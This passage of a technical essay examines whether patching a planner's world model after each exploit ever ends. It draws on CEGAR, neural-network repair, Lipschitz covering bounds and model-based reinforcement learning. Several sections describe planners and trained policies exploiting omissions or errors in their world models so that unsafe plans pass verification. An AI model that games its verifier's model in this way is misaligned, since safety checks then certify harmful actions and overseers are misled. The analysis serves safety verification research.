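*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes both errors in safety filters, which use a learned world model to block dangerous actions. When the model predicts incorrectly, the filter can become too cautious or, "more dangerously", overconfident about unsafe situations. The paper proposes estimating the model's error from observations during operation and adjusting the safety estimate accordingly.

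A wrong prediction often involves both errors. If the model predicts that an action leads to state B when it really leads to state D, the model includes a step to B that the world lacks and omits the actual step to D. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a real case of omission in software, in which attackers broke into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

Planners are especially likely to run into a model's omissions, because a route looks better than it is when the model leaves out one of its dangers. Aguilar Martín measured this in a small board game in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026). Language models can write a game's rules as a program, which a planner then uses to search for good moves. Developers usually accept the program once it predicts every move correctly in a sample of random games. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule that decides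 only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

A model without this rule could pass the check with no errors, and it was right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited. Yet the planner scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an opponent that used the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides used them. These failures were lost games rather than accidents, and Aguilar Martín designed the rule to expose the problem, but the result shows that average accuracy can reveal little about how well a planner performs.

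### At most 400 corrections

In a small enough world, the process of finding exploits and patching the model must eventually end. Suppose a robot has 100 possible states and four actions: forward, back, left and right. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and the robot can always observe its state. The world model is a table that gives the next state for each of the 400 combinations of state and action. Suppose also that the specification correctly identifies the failure states.

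Suppose a plan passes in the table but leads to failure in the world. The predicted path and the real path start in the same state and later differ. Just before they first differ, the robot takes the planned action in the predicted state but arrives somewhere else, so the table's entry for that state and action is wrong. The patch replaces that entry with the state the robot reached. Because the world is deterministic, the new entry is correct and never needs to change again. Each patch reduces the number of wrong entries by at least one, so there can be at most 400 patches.

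If 12 entries are wrong at the start, there can be at most 12 patches, but nobody knows that number in advance. In this set-up, every patch also follows a real failure. Handling a spurious counterexample takes CEGAR some computing time, whereas 12 exploits could cause 12 accidents unless the developers can test somewhere safe.

The finished table may still contain errors. If an entry wrongly predicts failure, no plan that passes will use it, so the robot may never discover that the action is safe. Patching exploits ensures that any plan that passes is safe, but it doesn't find all the safe plans.

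### Stopping before the end

If CEGAR runs out of time, it returns "unknown". Even an unfinished abstraction never certifies an unsafe system, because it is an over-approximation. An unfinished series of patches to a planner's model doesn't provide this guarantee, and even a correct patch can make the model certify a plan it used to reject.

Suppose the robot starts in state A, F is a failure state, and the other states are harmless. The model predicts that "forward" leads from A to B, but it really leads to D. The robot tries the plan "forward, forward", fails, and its developers correct both entries that the run used:

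| Plan from A | Path in the world | Model before the patch | Model after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward, forward | A, D, F | A, B, C: passes | A, D, F: rejected |
| forward, left | A, D, F | A, B, F: rejected | A, D, E: passes |

The second plan was always unsafe, but before the patch the model rejected it only because it wrongly placed the robot in B. The patched model correctly places the robot in D, but its entry for "left" in D is also wrong, so it accepts the plan. If the entries for "right" and "back" have the same error, the patch removes one unsafe plan and lets in three.

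If the entry for "forward" in D had also been wrong, correcting only the first wrong entry could have let the plan that had just failed pass again. CEGAR's progress property rules out such a repetition.

Comparing observations with the world model's predictions while the AI system runs can reduce the danger, and both Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann recommend it. In the example, the robot could notice that it is in D instead of B and hand over to a backup controller before its second action. This works only if the first sign of an error comes before the harm and the backup is safe in a state that the planner did not expect. Dalrymple and colleagues add that switching off may be unsafe, as it would be for the controller of a moving car.

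### CEGAR inside a planner

If a planner has a complete description of its task, it can use ordinary CEGAR and the guarantee still holds. In classical planning, the task has finitely many states and deterministic actions, and the planner looks for an optimal sequence of actions from the initial state to a goal. The method in Seipp and Helmert's *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning* (2018) starts with one abstract state that contains every concrete state. It finds an optimal plan in the abstraction, replays it in the task description, and splits an abstract state where the plan first fails. The spurious counterexample here is a plan that reaches the goal only in the abstraction.

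In their example, a robot has to move a ball from room A to room B. The robot can be in either room, and the ball can be in room A, in room B or in the robot's gripper, which makes six states. Every action costs 1.

| Abstract states | Cheapest abstract plan | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing | The ball is not in room B |
| 2 | Drop the ball in B | The robot is in A without the ball |
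| 3 | Move to B, drop the ball | The robot is not holding the ball |
| 4 | Move to B, drop the ball | After the move, the ball is still in A and not in the gripper |
| 5 | Grab the ball, move to B, drop it | It works |

Six states that start in one class can be split at most five times, and the method needs four splits. Seipp and Helmert prove that their loop must end because, as on any finite system, only finitely many splits are possible.

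Stopping early is harmless here too, and even useful, because each abstraction gives a lower bound on the cost of a real plan. Every real plan has a counterpart in the abstraction, so the lowest-cost abstract plan never costs more than the lowest-cost real one. In this example, the successive bounds are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Seipp and Helmert normally stop refining at a time or memory limit and use the lower bounds to guide a separate search. An earlier method, *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012), instead keeps refining until it finds a workable plan or shows that none exists.

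All of this applies to the task as described to the planner. Suppose the real gripper drops the ball whenever the robot moves. The method would still return "grab, move, drop", because it replays the plan in the description, which omits the fault. Refinement would then end with a plan that solves the described task but exploits this omission and fails on the real robot.

### Five premises in an open world

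The termination argument for finite systems requires finitely many states, an exact test for spurious counterexamples, a split in every round, and no later refinement that undoes a split. The 400-entry table satisfies the corresponding premises for patching, but each of them can fail in an open world.

There may be infinitely many possible corrections, because the developers do not know everything the model should contain. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes this point about software that AI agents write. Enlarging a model can narrow the gap between the model and the world, but someone must then check whether the enlarged model is faithful. The world may also change after that check. Developers can be certain of closing the gap only if they explicitly limit what counts as the world, as in the 400-entry example.

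Testing a plan against the world is also less exact than testing a path against a program. Running a plan once shows only what happened on that occasion. A better simulator can test more cases, but it is another model and may have omissions of its own. After an accident, it may be unclear what to patch. Yu (2026) points out in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that errors can enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of plans, the execution of actions and later updates, as well as the model's predictions.

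Even when the developers know what is wrong, a patch may not correct it. Changing a table entry is easy, but many models are not tables. Aguilar Martín tried to repair game programs written by a language model, using examples of the missing rule that included situations a competent planner reaches. The language model did not infer the rule in any of the set-ups tested, although it could write correct code for rules stated in the prompt. Some artificial examples made the programs worse, so later repairs can also break parts that were correct. The experiments used only models from the GPT-5 family, and other models might do better.

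Patching needs a fifth premise, that the search for exploits is exhaustive. CEGAR satisfies it automatically because its model checker covers the whole abstraction. A planner's failure to find more exploits proves that none remain only if its search covered every plan that the model accepts and someone could compare each one with the world.

The robot has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, plans with ten actions. A planner that tries 10,000 of them without a failure has covered less than 1%. If the developers can place the robot in each state, they can instead check every plan of any length with 400 single-step tests, because what happens next in this small world depends only on the current state and the action. Those tests would not be enough if earlier events also mattered.

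A stronger verifier does not help with this premise. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof that people can read and check. Level 4 is an automated search for failures, level 6 is a search that would eventually cover every input, and at level 8 the user also knows how much is left to cover. But even a level 10 proof covers only what the world model contains, and an exploit by definition passes verification in that model.

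Random testing can miss the omissions that matter most. Aguilar Martín notes that if a fraction r of random games trigger a rule, N random games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For the tiebreak rule, where r is 2.5%, 20 games miss it about 60% of the time and 100 games about 8%. Rarer rules need much larger samples. The expected harm is the probability of missing the rule multiplied by the loss from playing without it.

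Testing where a competent planner would go can work much better than testing at random. Aguilar Martín built a game with hidden information, called Beacon, and a model that infers the hidden part incorrectly. A check with 2,000 random play-throughs found no errors in 8,156 comparisons, yet a planner using the model lost every game. Replacing one random play-through with one by a trusted planner revealed four errors. However, the trusted planner used the correct model of the game and the referee had the true rules, and developers of a world model for the physical world have neither.

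### A table that never settles

The patching argument can fail even in a world with few states if the table leaves out something that affects the result. Suppose that in state J, "forward" leads to K or L, depending on the position of a switch that the robot cannot see. In K, going left is safe and going right leads to failure. In L, the reverse is true.

If the table's entry for "forward" in J is K, the plan "forward, left" passes. Then the switch sends the robot to L, where going left leads to failure, and the developers change the entry to L. Now "forward, right" passes, but it fails when the switch changes back and the robot arrives in K. The developers change the entry back to K. As long as the switch keeps changing between runs, each correction allows another exploit.

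Each patch records a true observation but undoes the previous patch. The number of wrong entries stops falling because no single value is right. The table still has only 400 entries, so a finite model does not guarantee termination if the world has more states than the model can distinguish.

The obvious repair is to add the switch to the state. If the developers can observe it and no other hidden factor matters, the model then has 200 states and 800 entries, and the original argument holds again. Each further two-way switch doubles the table, so ten switches in total would give 102,400 states and 409,600 entries. The developers can also add only the switches they know about.

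Checking transitions may not reveal this kind of error. In games with hidden information, a model must represent both how the game changes and what each player can see. Aguilar Martín tested a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board, but left the hiding rule out of the instructions. The resulting program predicted every transition correctly but gave the right observation only 2% of the time.

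### Keeping every observed outcome

The refinement loop again terminates if each entry holds a set of possible outcomes and patches only add outcomes to that set. After the first failure, the entry for "forward" in J becomes {K, L} and stays that way. The verifier accepts a plan only if it avoids failure for every combination of listed outcomes.

With this rule, every exploit includes at least one step that is missing from the sets, and the patch adds it. If all the steps of the failed run were already in the sets, the model would contain the path to failure and the verifier would have rejected the plan. Each entry starts with one outcome and can have at most 100, so there can be at most 400 × 99, or 39,600, patches. This bound holds however the hidden switch behaves, provided the robot can still observe which of the 100 states it is in.

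Stopping early also becomes less dangerous. Adding an outcome can only make the verifier reject more plans, so a patch never allows an unsafe plan that an earlier version of the model excluded. In the earlier example, the entry for "forward" in A would become {B, D}, and "forward, left" would still fail when "forward" leads to B. But the verifier may still certify unsafe plans if the model is unfinished, because some outcomes may be missing.

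The developers also can't tell when they have added the last missing outcome. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 tries has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 independent tests. The limit of 39,600 patches doesn't limit how long the next missing outcome may take to appear.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model gives a set of probability distributions for each state and action, which allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. They suggest a similar approach for people, whose behaviour may be too complex for a model that is both accurate and understandable. The model would list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to establish safety for each one.

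This makes the verifier less precise. With {K, L}, it rejects both "forward, left" and "forward, right", since each fails for one position of the switch. It can still pass a policy that checks the state after the first step and then goes left in K or right in L. But if an entry grows to include a failure state, the verifier rejects every plan that may use that entry, however rare the failure is.

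Sets also don't record how outcomes are correlated. Suppose one switch controls two forks in a row and sends the robot left at both or right at both. The robot fails only if it goes left at the first fork and right at the second, which the switch makes impossible. The sets list both directions at each fork, so the model includes the impossible route and the verifier rejects a safe plan. This is an ordinary spurious counterexample. Splitting the states by the switch's position would remove it, but the developers would first have to discover that the switch exists.

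## When patching a continuous or learned world model ends

If a robot has 100 states and four actions, its developers have finitely many table entries to correct. But a real robot's position and speed can take any value in a range, and developers usually fit a model to data instead of filling in a table. To patch such a model, they adjust its parameters until it correctly predicts the latest failure. The model could still be wrong about infinitely many other plans, so patching is certain to end only if each correction also fixes the predictions for nearby plans.

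### Exploits that keep their distance

Suppose a delivery robot's plan has two settings, its speed and how sharply it turns, and each runs from 0 to 1. The plan's clearance is the distance in metres by which the robot misses the nearest obstacle, and is negative if the robot hits something. The distance between two plans is the larger of their differences in speed and turn sharpness.

Suppose the clearances of any two plans a distance d apart differ by at most Ld, where L is a constant the developers know. Suppose also that they measure the clearance exactly whenever the robot tries a plan. They always choose a model that matches every measurement so far and obeys the same limit. Such a model exists because the true clearance has both properties.

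For this argument, an exploit is any plan for which the model's prediction is wrong by more than a tolerance ε. If the verifier passes only plans with a predicted clearance of at least ε, every plan that passes and then hits something is an exploit.

Take a plan the robot has tried and another plan at distance d from it. The prediction and the truth agree at the first plan, and each changes by at most Ld on the way to the second. At the second plan they therefore differ by at most 2Ld, which is no more than ε as long as d is at most

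r = ε/(2L).

Each observation repairs the model everywhere within distance r of the observed point, so every new exploit must be more than r away from all earlier ones.

If L is 5 and ε is one metre, r is 0.1. Dividing each of the two settings' ranges into ten equal parts gives 100 square cells. Two plans in the same cell differ by at most 0.1 in each setting, so no cell can contain two exploits, and there can be at most 100 patches. With six settings, the bound is a million. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 4 for two settings and by 64 for six. A plan with ten steps and two settings per step has twenty settings, which raises the bound to 10²⁰.

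Measurement errors also raise the bound. If measurements can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres and the model only has to match them to within that error, r falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the bound becomes 400 patches for two settings and 64 million for six. If measurements can be wrong by half a metre, the argument gives no bound.

Some observations determine the outcome for plans well outside their own cell. If a plan has a clearance of three metres and L is 5, no plan within 0.6 of it can hit anything. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021) uses a similar idea to find a function's maximum with a guaranteed accuracy. Its bounds depend on how many well-separated points fit into each region, with wider spacing where the function is far below its maximum.

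Developers who know L can also avoid unsafe plans before patching ends by having the model predict the lowest clearance consistent with the measurements and L. This prediction never exceeds the true clearance, so the model's only remaining errors are rejections of safe plans, as in CEGAR. At first, the model accepts only plans close to ones that have already succeeded, so the robot has to start from a plan known to be safe and work outwards.

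### Unknown limits and sudden jumps

If the developers don't know L, they can start with a low guess and double it whenever the measurements contradict it. For example, clearances of 2 and 1.5 metres for plans 0.1 apart show that L is at least 5. The guess never reaches twice the true value, so the exploits are still at least a minimum distance apart and patching still ends. But measurements can only show that a guess is too low, so the developers can't tell when they have found the last exploit, just as a user of Relax can't tell whether the next language contains a proof.

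If the outcome can jump, no Lipschitz constant L exists. Suppose a robot topples a block when it pushes harder than 1/3 on some scale, and each patch makes the model reject the push that failed and every harder one. The failed pushes could be 2/3, 1/2, 5/12, 3/8 and so on, each halving the remaining gap to 1/3. The patching then never ends, and a tolerance on the size of the error doesn't help, because the model is completely wrong about the block every time.

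A tolerance on the push does help. If each patch also rejects pushes up to 0.01 weaker than the one that failed, the exploits are more than 0.01 apart, so there can be at most 100 of them. But the model may then reject some safe pushes just below 1/3.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) proves that something similar can happen with every infinite family of yes-or-no models. As long as infinitely many models fit the answers so far, some of them disagree on some input, and at least one of the two possible answers fits infinitely many of them. Repeating this step produces an endless sequence of inputs, and on each one a model that fits all earlier answers can still be wrong. So no fixed number of corrections is enough for the whole family, unless the developers accept some tolerance.

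### Simple models and a single neuron

Stronger assumptions about the model can reduce the bound. Suppose the developers know that the clearance is a weighted sum of the plan's settings, but don't know the weights. If measurements are exact, the model can be wrong only about plans that are not linear combinations of plans already measured. With six settings, this can happen at most six times, compared with a million under the covering argument.

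The eluder dimension generalises this count. It measures how often, in the worst case, a model that fits all earlier decisions can still be wrong about a new one (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023).

This number can be very large even for a single ReLU neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the larger of that sum and 0. Suppose the inputs are directions in space, represented by vectors of length 1, and the correct output is always 0. With suitable weights and a constant subtracted from the sum, a neuron can output ε in one direction and 0 in every direction far enough from it. Testing the first direction exposes the error, but the next model can make the same error in an untested direction.

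*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) shows that d dimensions contain at least (1/2ε)^(d/2) sufficiently separated directions. For ε = 0.05, that is 1,000 directions in six dimensions and ten billion in twenty. This worst case requires an unlucky choice of model in every round. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic and a different algorithm does better for this kind of neuron.

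### Repairing a network one counterexample at a time

Counterexamples can also guide the repair of neural networks. A verifier looks for an input on which a trained network violates its specification. A repair step then changes the weights so that the network satisfies the specification on all the counterexamples found so far, and the cycle repeats. The verifier can examine the network completely, which makes this easier than finding a world model's errors about the world. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) asked whether the cycle must end.

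Counterexample-guided repair provably terminates for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single neurons if the specification is linear and each input has a fixed range. The worst violation is then at a corner of the box of possible inputs, or can be moved to one. If the verifier returns the worst violation each time, every counterexample can be taken to be a corner. Each repaired model satisfies the specification at all the corners returned so far, so no corner is returned twice. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so there are at most 2ⁿ repairs.

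With one input, there are only two corners, so a tool can impose both conditions at once and skip the cycle. Boetius and colleagues tried this on 100 regression models that predict where a number appears in a sorted list. When the predictions had to be within 100 places of the truth, 72% of the models met their specification, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing repair tools, which were limited to two and five repair steps.

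The guarantee fails if the inputs are unbounded. In one example from Boetius and colleagues, a network has a single adjustable weight θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x, and the repair step chooses θ to keep the first output small. If θ starts at 1, both outputs are 0 at x = 1, so the repair raises θ to 2. The network then fails at x = 2, the next repair raises θ to 3, and so on forever. Setting θ to −1 would satisfy the specification for every x, but the repair step never chooses it because any positive θ makes the first output smaller.

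Even with bounded inputs, repair can go on forever if the verifier returns any violation instead of the worst one. Suppose θ − x must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and each repair chooses the smallest θ that works for the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, the next repair sets θ to 1, which is the solution. But the verifier may instead return x = 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each repair then sets θ to the latest of these values, so θ approaches 1/2 instead of 1.

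A tolerance guarantees termination in this example. If the verifier ignores violations of 0.01 or less, each repair must raise θ by more than 0.01, so fewer than 100 repairs are possible. The final model may still violate the specification by up to 0.01.

For neural networks with bounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues leave open whether counterexample-guided repair terminates, even with a verifier that always returns the worst violation. That violation can be anywhere in the input region, and it can move whenever the weights change. A later paper, *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), extends the method to learned control policies and repeats that termination is not guaranteed in general.

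The covering argument proves that repair terminates under two extra assumptions. Suppose each repaired network satisfies the specification with margin at least ε on all earlier counterexamples, and its margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The specification then holds within ε/L of each earlier counterexample, so the next counterexample must be farther away, and only finitely many fit in the input box. With five inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 10²⁰ repairs. Ordinary training doesn't keep L below a fixed limit, so the argument doesn't establish whether repair terminates in general.

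### Finite weights and finite grids

Computers store each weight with a fixed number of bits, so a network has only finitely many weight settings. If each repair step searches these settings exactly, a setting that a counterexample has ruled out cannot recur, so repair must end. A network with 13,305 weights of 32 bits each could take up to 2^425,760 rounds.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that most repair tools instead treat the weights as real numbers and round them afterwards. It places the two versions of the problem in different complexity classes and recommends that a tool state which one it solves. Rounding can also undo a repair that was correct for the unrounded weights.

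Some recent methods build finiteness into the procedure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its repairs end, assuming a finite time horizon, a policy divided into finitely many parts, and finitely many ways to continue after a repair.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a grid to avoid repeated counterexamples. It repairs a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Every state in the region is within η of some grid point, so a condition that holds at each grid point with a margin of at least Lη also holds between them. The method changes only the last layer of the network, so one linear program is enough to find the new weights. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

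### Thirty-four aircraft networks

Boetius and colleagues also tested how often repair fails to end in practice. One set of tests used ACAS Xu, neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. 34 of these networks could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice even when the other aircraft was far away and slow. Another set used 50 groups of 25 images of handwritten digits, and the repaired network had to classify each image correctly after small changes to its pixels.

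| Networks | Cases | Repaired using the worst violation | Repaired using any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 28 | 34 |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Database lookup | 50 | 46 | 46 |

The verifier with the weaker theoretical guarantee did at least as well on every set. Finding the worst violation often reduced the number of repairs, but each search took longer, and some runs reached the three-hour limit. In the other failures, the repair step could not correct all the counterexamples it had. Boetius and colleagues saw no run with either verifier in which the number of repairs grew exceedingly high.

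The endless sequence from the theory may therefore be rare in practice, at least on networks as small as the ACAS Xu ones, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Modern world models that predict video are far larger, and no verifier can check them completely.

An older method in optimisation has a similar gap between theory and practice. *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2008) describes a method that alternates between choosing a design and finding the conditions in which that design does worst. The paper proves that the method converges if the worst-case search is exact. For approximate searches, it reports only that the method seems to work very well.

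### Cutting away candidates

Counting the candidates that remain can give a much smaller bound than counting the places where a model may be wrong. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) uses this approach to prove that controllers are stable. A control Lyapunov function is like a measure of energy that is 0 at the target state. In every other state it is positive, and some control action reduces it. A controller that always chooses such an action brings the system to the target.

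One test system is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside, and the goal is to bring the cart to rest. The candidate functions are sums of ten terms with unknown coefficients, each between −100 and 100. In each round, the method chooses a candidate, and a verifier looks for a state where it fails. An existing controller, which has not been proven safe, then supplies an action for that state. The next candidate must be positive there and decrease under that action.

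Both conditions are linear in the coefficients, so each counterexample cuts the set of remaining candidates along a flat boundary and discards the side containing the failed candidate. If that candidate is near the edge of the set, the cut may remove little. The method therefore finds the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set and uses its centre as the next candidate. With r coefficients, each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the set's volume, which is 90% for the cart. The largest ellipsoid that fits in the new set has at most 8/9 of the previous ellipsoid's volume.

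Repeatedly removing a fraction never reduces a volume to zero, so the proof needs a tolerance. The method stops when the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius δ. If the coefficients start between −Δ and Δ, this takes at most

r × ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

rounds. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan set Δ to 100 and δ to 0.001, which gives about 98 rounds per coefficient, or 978 for the cart. A grid that divided each coefficient's range into steps of 0.002 would have 10⁵⁰ cells. In the experiment, the method found a function for the cart after 76 rounds and 8 minutes. Across all the test systems, successful runs took between 25 and 124 rounds.

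If the method stops without finding a function, one may still exist. The failure rules out only functions that would still fit the demonstrations after any change of up to δ in the coefficients. The verifier also uses an approximation that may reject valid functions. On the cart, the method failed after 118 rounds with a coarse version of the verifier but succeeded after 76 with a more precise one.

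As in network repair, asking for the worst violation reduced the number of rounds but took longer. For the cart, the rounds fell from 76 to 36 while the time rose from 8 to 14 minutes. The demonstrations mattered more than the choice of counterexample. An earlier method by the same researchers, which used counterexamples alone, found no function for any of the test systems within two hours.

The small bound requires the coefficients to enter the conditions linearly. A neural network's weights do not, so a counterexample does not necessarily cut the set of possible weights along a flat boundary or remove a fixed share of it. The guarantee also applies only to the equations given to the verifier, which for the cart replace a sine with a polynomial. The loop corrects the Lyapunov function but does not correct any error in those equations.

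### Robots trained in a model that keeps changing

Correcting a learned model while a policy trains inside it goes back at least to Dyna, a family of algorithms that Richard Sutton described in 1991. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 apply repeated correction to modern world models. They resemble patching a planner's world model more than network repair does, because the errors are about the world. They give good reasons to correct a model repeatedly but little evidence about whether the corrections end.

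*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) studied DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy entirely on its world model's predictions. When the agent could not collect new data, its policy exploited the model's errors and moved further from good behaviour. When it could, it went where the model predicted high rewards, checked those predictions against what happened, and corrected the wrong ones. This kept the model accurate along the routes the policy took, but the model may be inaccurate along routes that the policy avoids and another planner might choose.

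Robot world models can be too optimistic because their training data contains mostly successful demonstrations. *VLAW* (2026) addresses this by running a policy on a real robot, labelling each attempt as a success or a failure, and training the world model on both. It also keeps training on the original data so that the model doesn't overfit the few new attempts. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes a similar loop, inspired by Dyna, in which the current policy gathers real experience, the world model learns from it, and the policy trains in the updated model.

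*Rollback* (2026) explains why correcting a world model once may not be enough. Its world model first learns from expert demonstrations, which include few of the situations that a failing policy creates. The model might predict that a block stays upright when it should topple, and a search for good actions could then count this mistake as a success. As the policy improves, it also moves towards the situations that the training data covers least. *Rollback* therefore keeps updating the world model throughout training.

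In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), people explored the world model with a virtual-reality headset and looked for places where it behaved wrongly. They then collected more real data there and retrained the model. They did seven rounds of this for a humanoid robot that had to pick up a box. Someone wearing a headset can try only a small part of what a policy might do, so exploits could remain even after a round in which they notice nothing wrong.

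The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that repeatedly collecting data in response to a model's errors needs further evaluation, including independent checks of which situations the generated data covers. It also warns that a model trained on its own measured errors may forget rare events and absorb the current policy's bias. Forgetting breaks the covering argument, which requires the model to keep matching every earlier observation. Retraining on old data makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

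The number of exploits found in each round would be better evidence, but only if the search stayed equally thorough. The policy changes along with the model, so a falling number could mean that the model has improved or that the new policy explores less. Running the same searches against every version of the model would help distinguish the two.

### When to stop

The reason for stopping determines what the developers can conclude about the remaining exploits:

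| Patching stops when | What the developers can conclude |
|---|---|
| An exhaustive check finds no error | Every plan that passes is safe |
| An exhaustive check finds no error above ε | Every plan that passes with a margin of at least ε is safe |
| 3,000 randomly chosen plans succeed in a row | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 1,000 plans chosen in the same way fail |
| The time or money runs out | The developers tested the last model no further than their budget allowed |

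An exhaustive check is possible for a small network or a known set of equations. For a world model, developers would have to try enough real plans to cover the space under a known L.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a tolerance and a time limit to decide when to stop training a function that keeps a system within a safe set. It retrains the function whenever the verifier finds a violation larger than the preset tolerance. The process succeeds when the verifier finds no such violation, and it counts as a failure if the time limit comes first. Reporting the two outcomes separately helps readers avoid mistaking a timeout for a proof.

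Random testing needs no knowledge of L. If 1 in 1,000 plans fail, the chance that 3,000 independently chosen plans all succeed is about 5%. The tests must come after the last patch, because the patched model already fits the earlier failures. The conclusion applies only to plans chosen in the same way. Testing the plans that a planner chooses for random tasks gives little evidence about that planner after more training, or about tasks that an adversary selects.

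Testing after every patch and stopping at the first clean result increases the chance of passing a model that should fail. If that chance is 5% in each of seven rounds, the overall chance could be as high as 35%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developers can allow each round a seventh of that, which requires about 4,940 tests per round instead of 3,000.

Some theorems limit the total number of failures without identifying the last one. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) gives a high-probability limit on how many of an agent's attempts fall more than ε short of the best possible result. The limit holds however long the agent runs, but it depends on the eluder dimension and grows at least as fast as 1/ε² as ε shrinks. An agent may still make a poor attempt after a long run of good ones.
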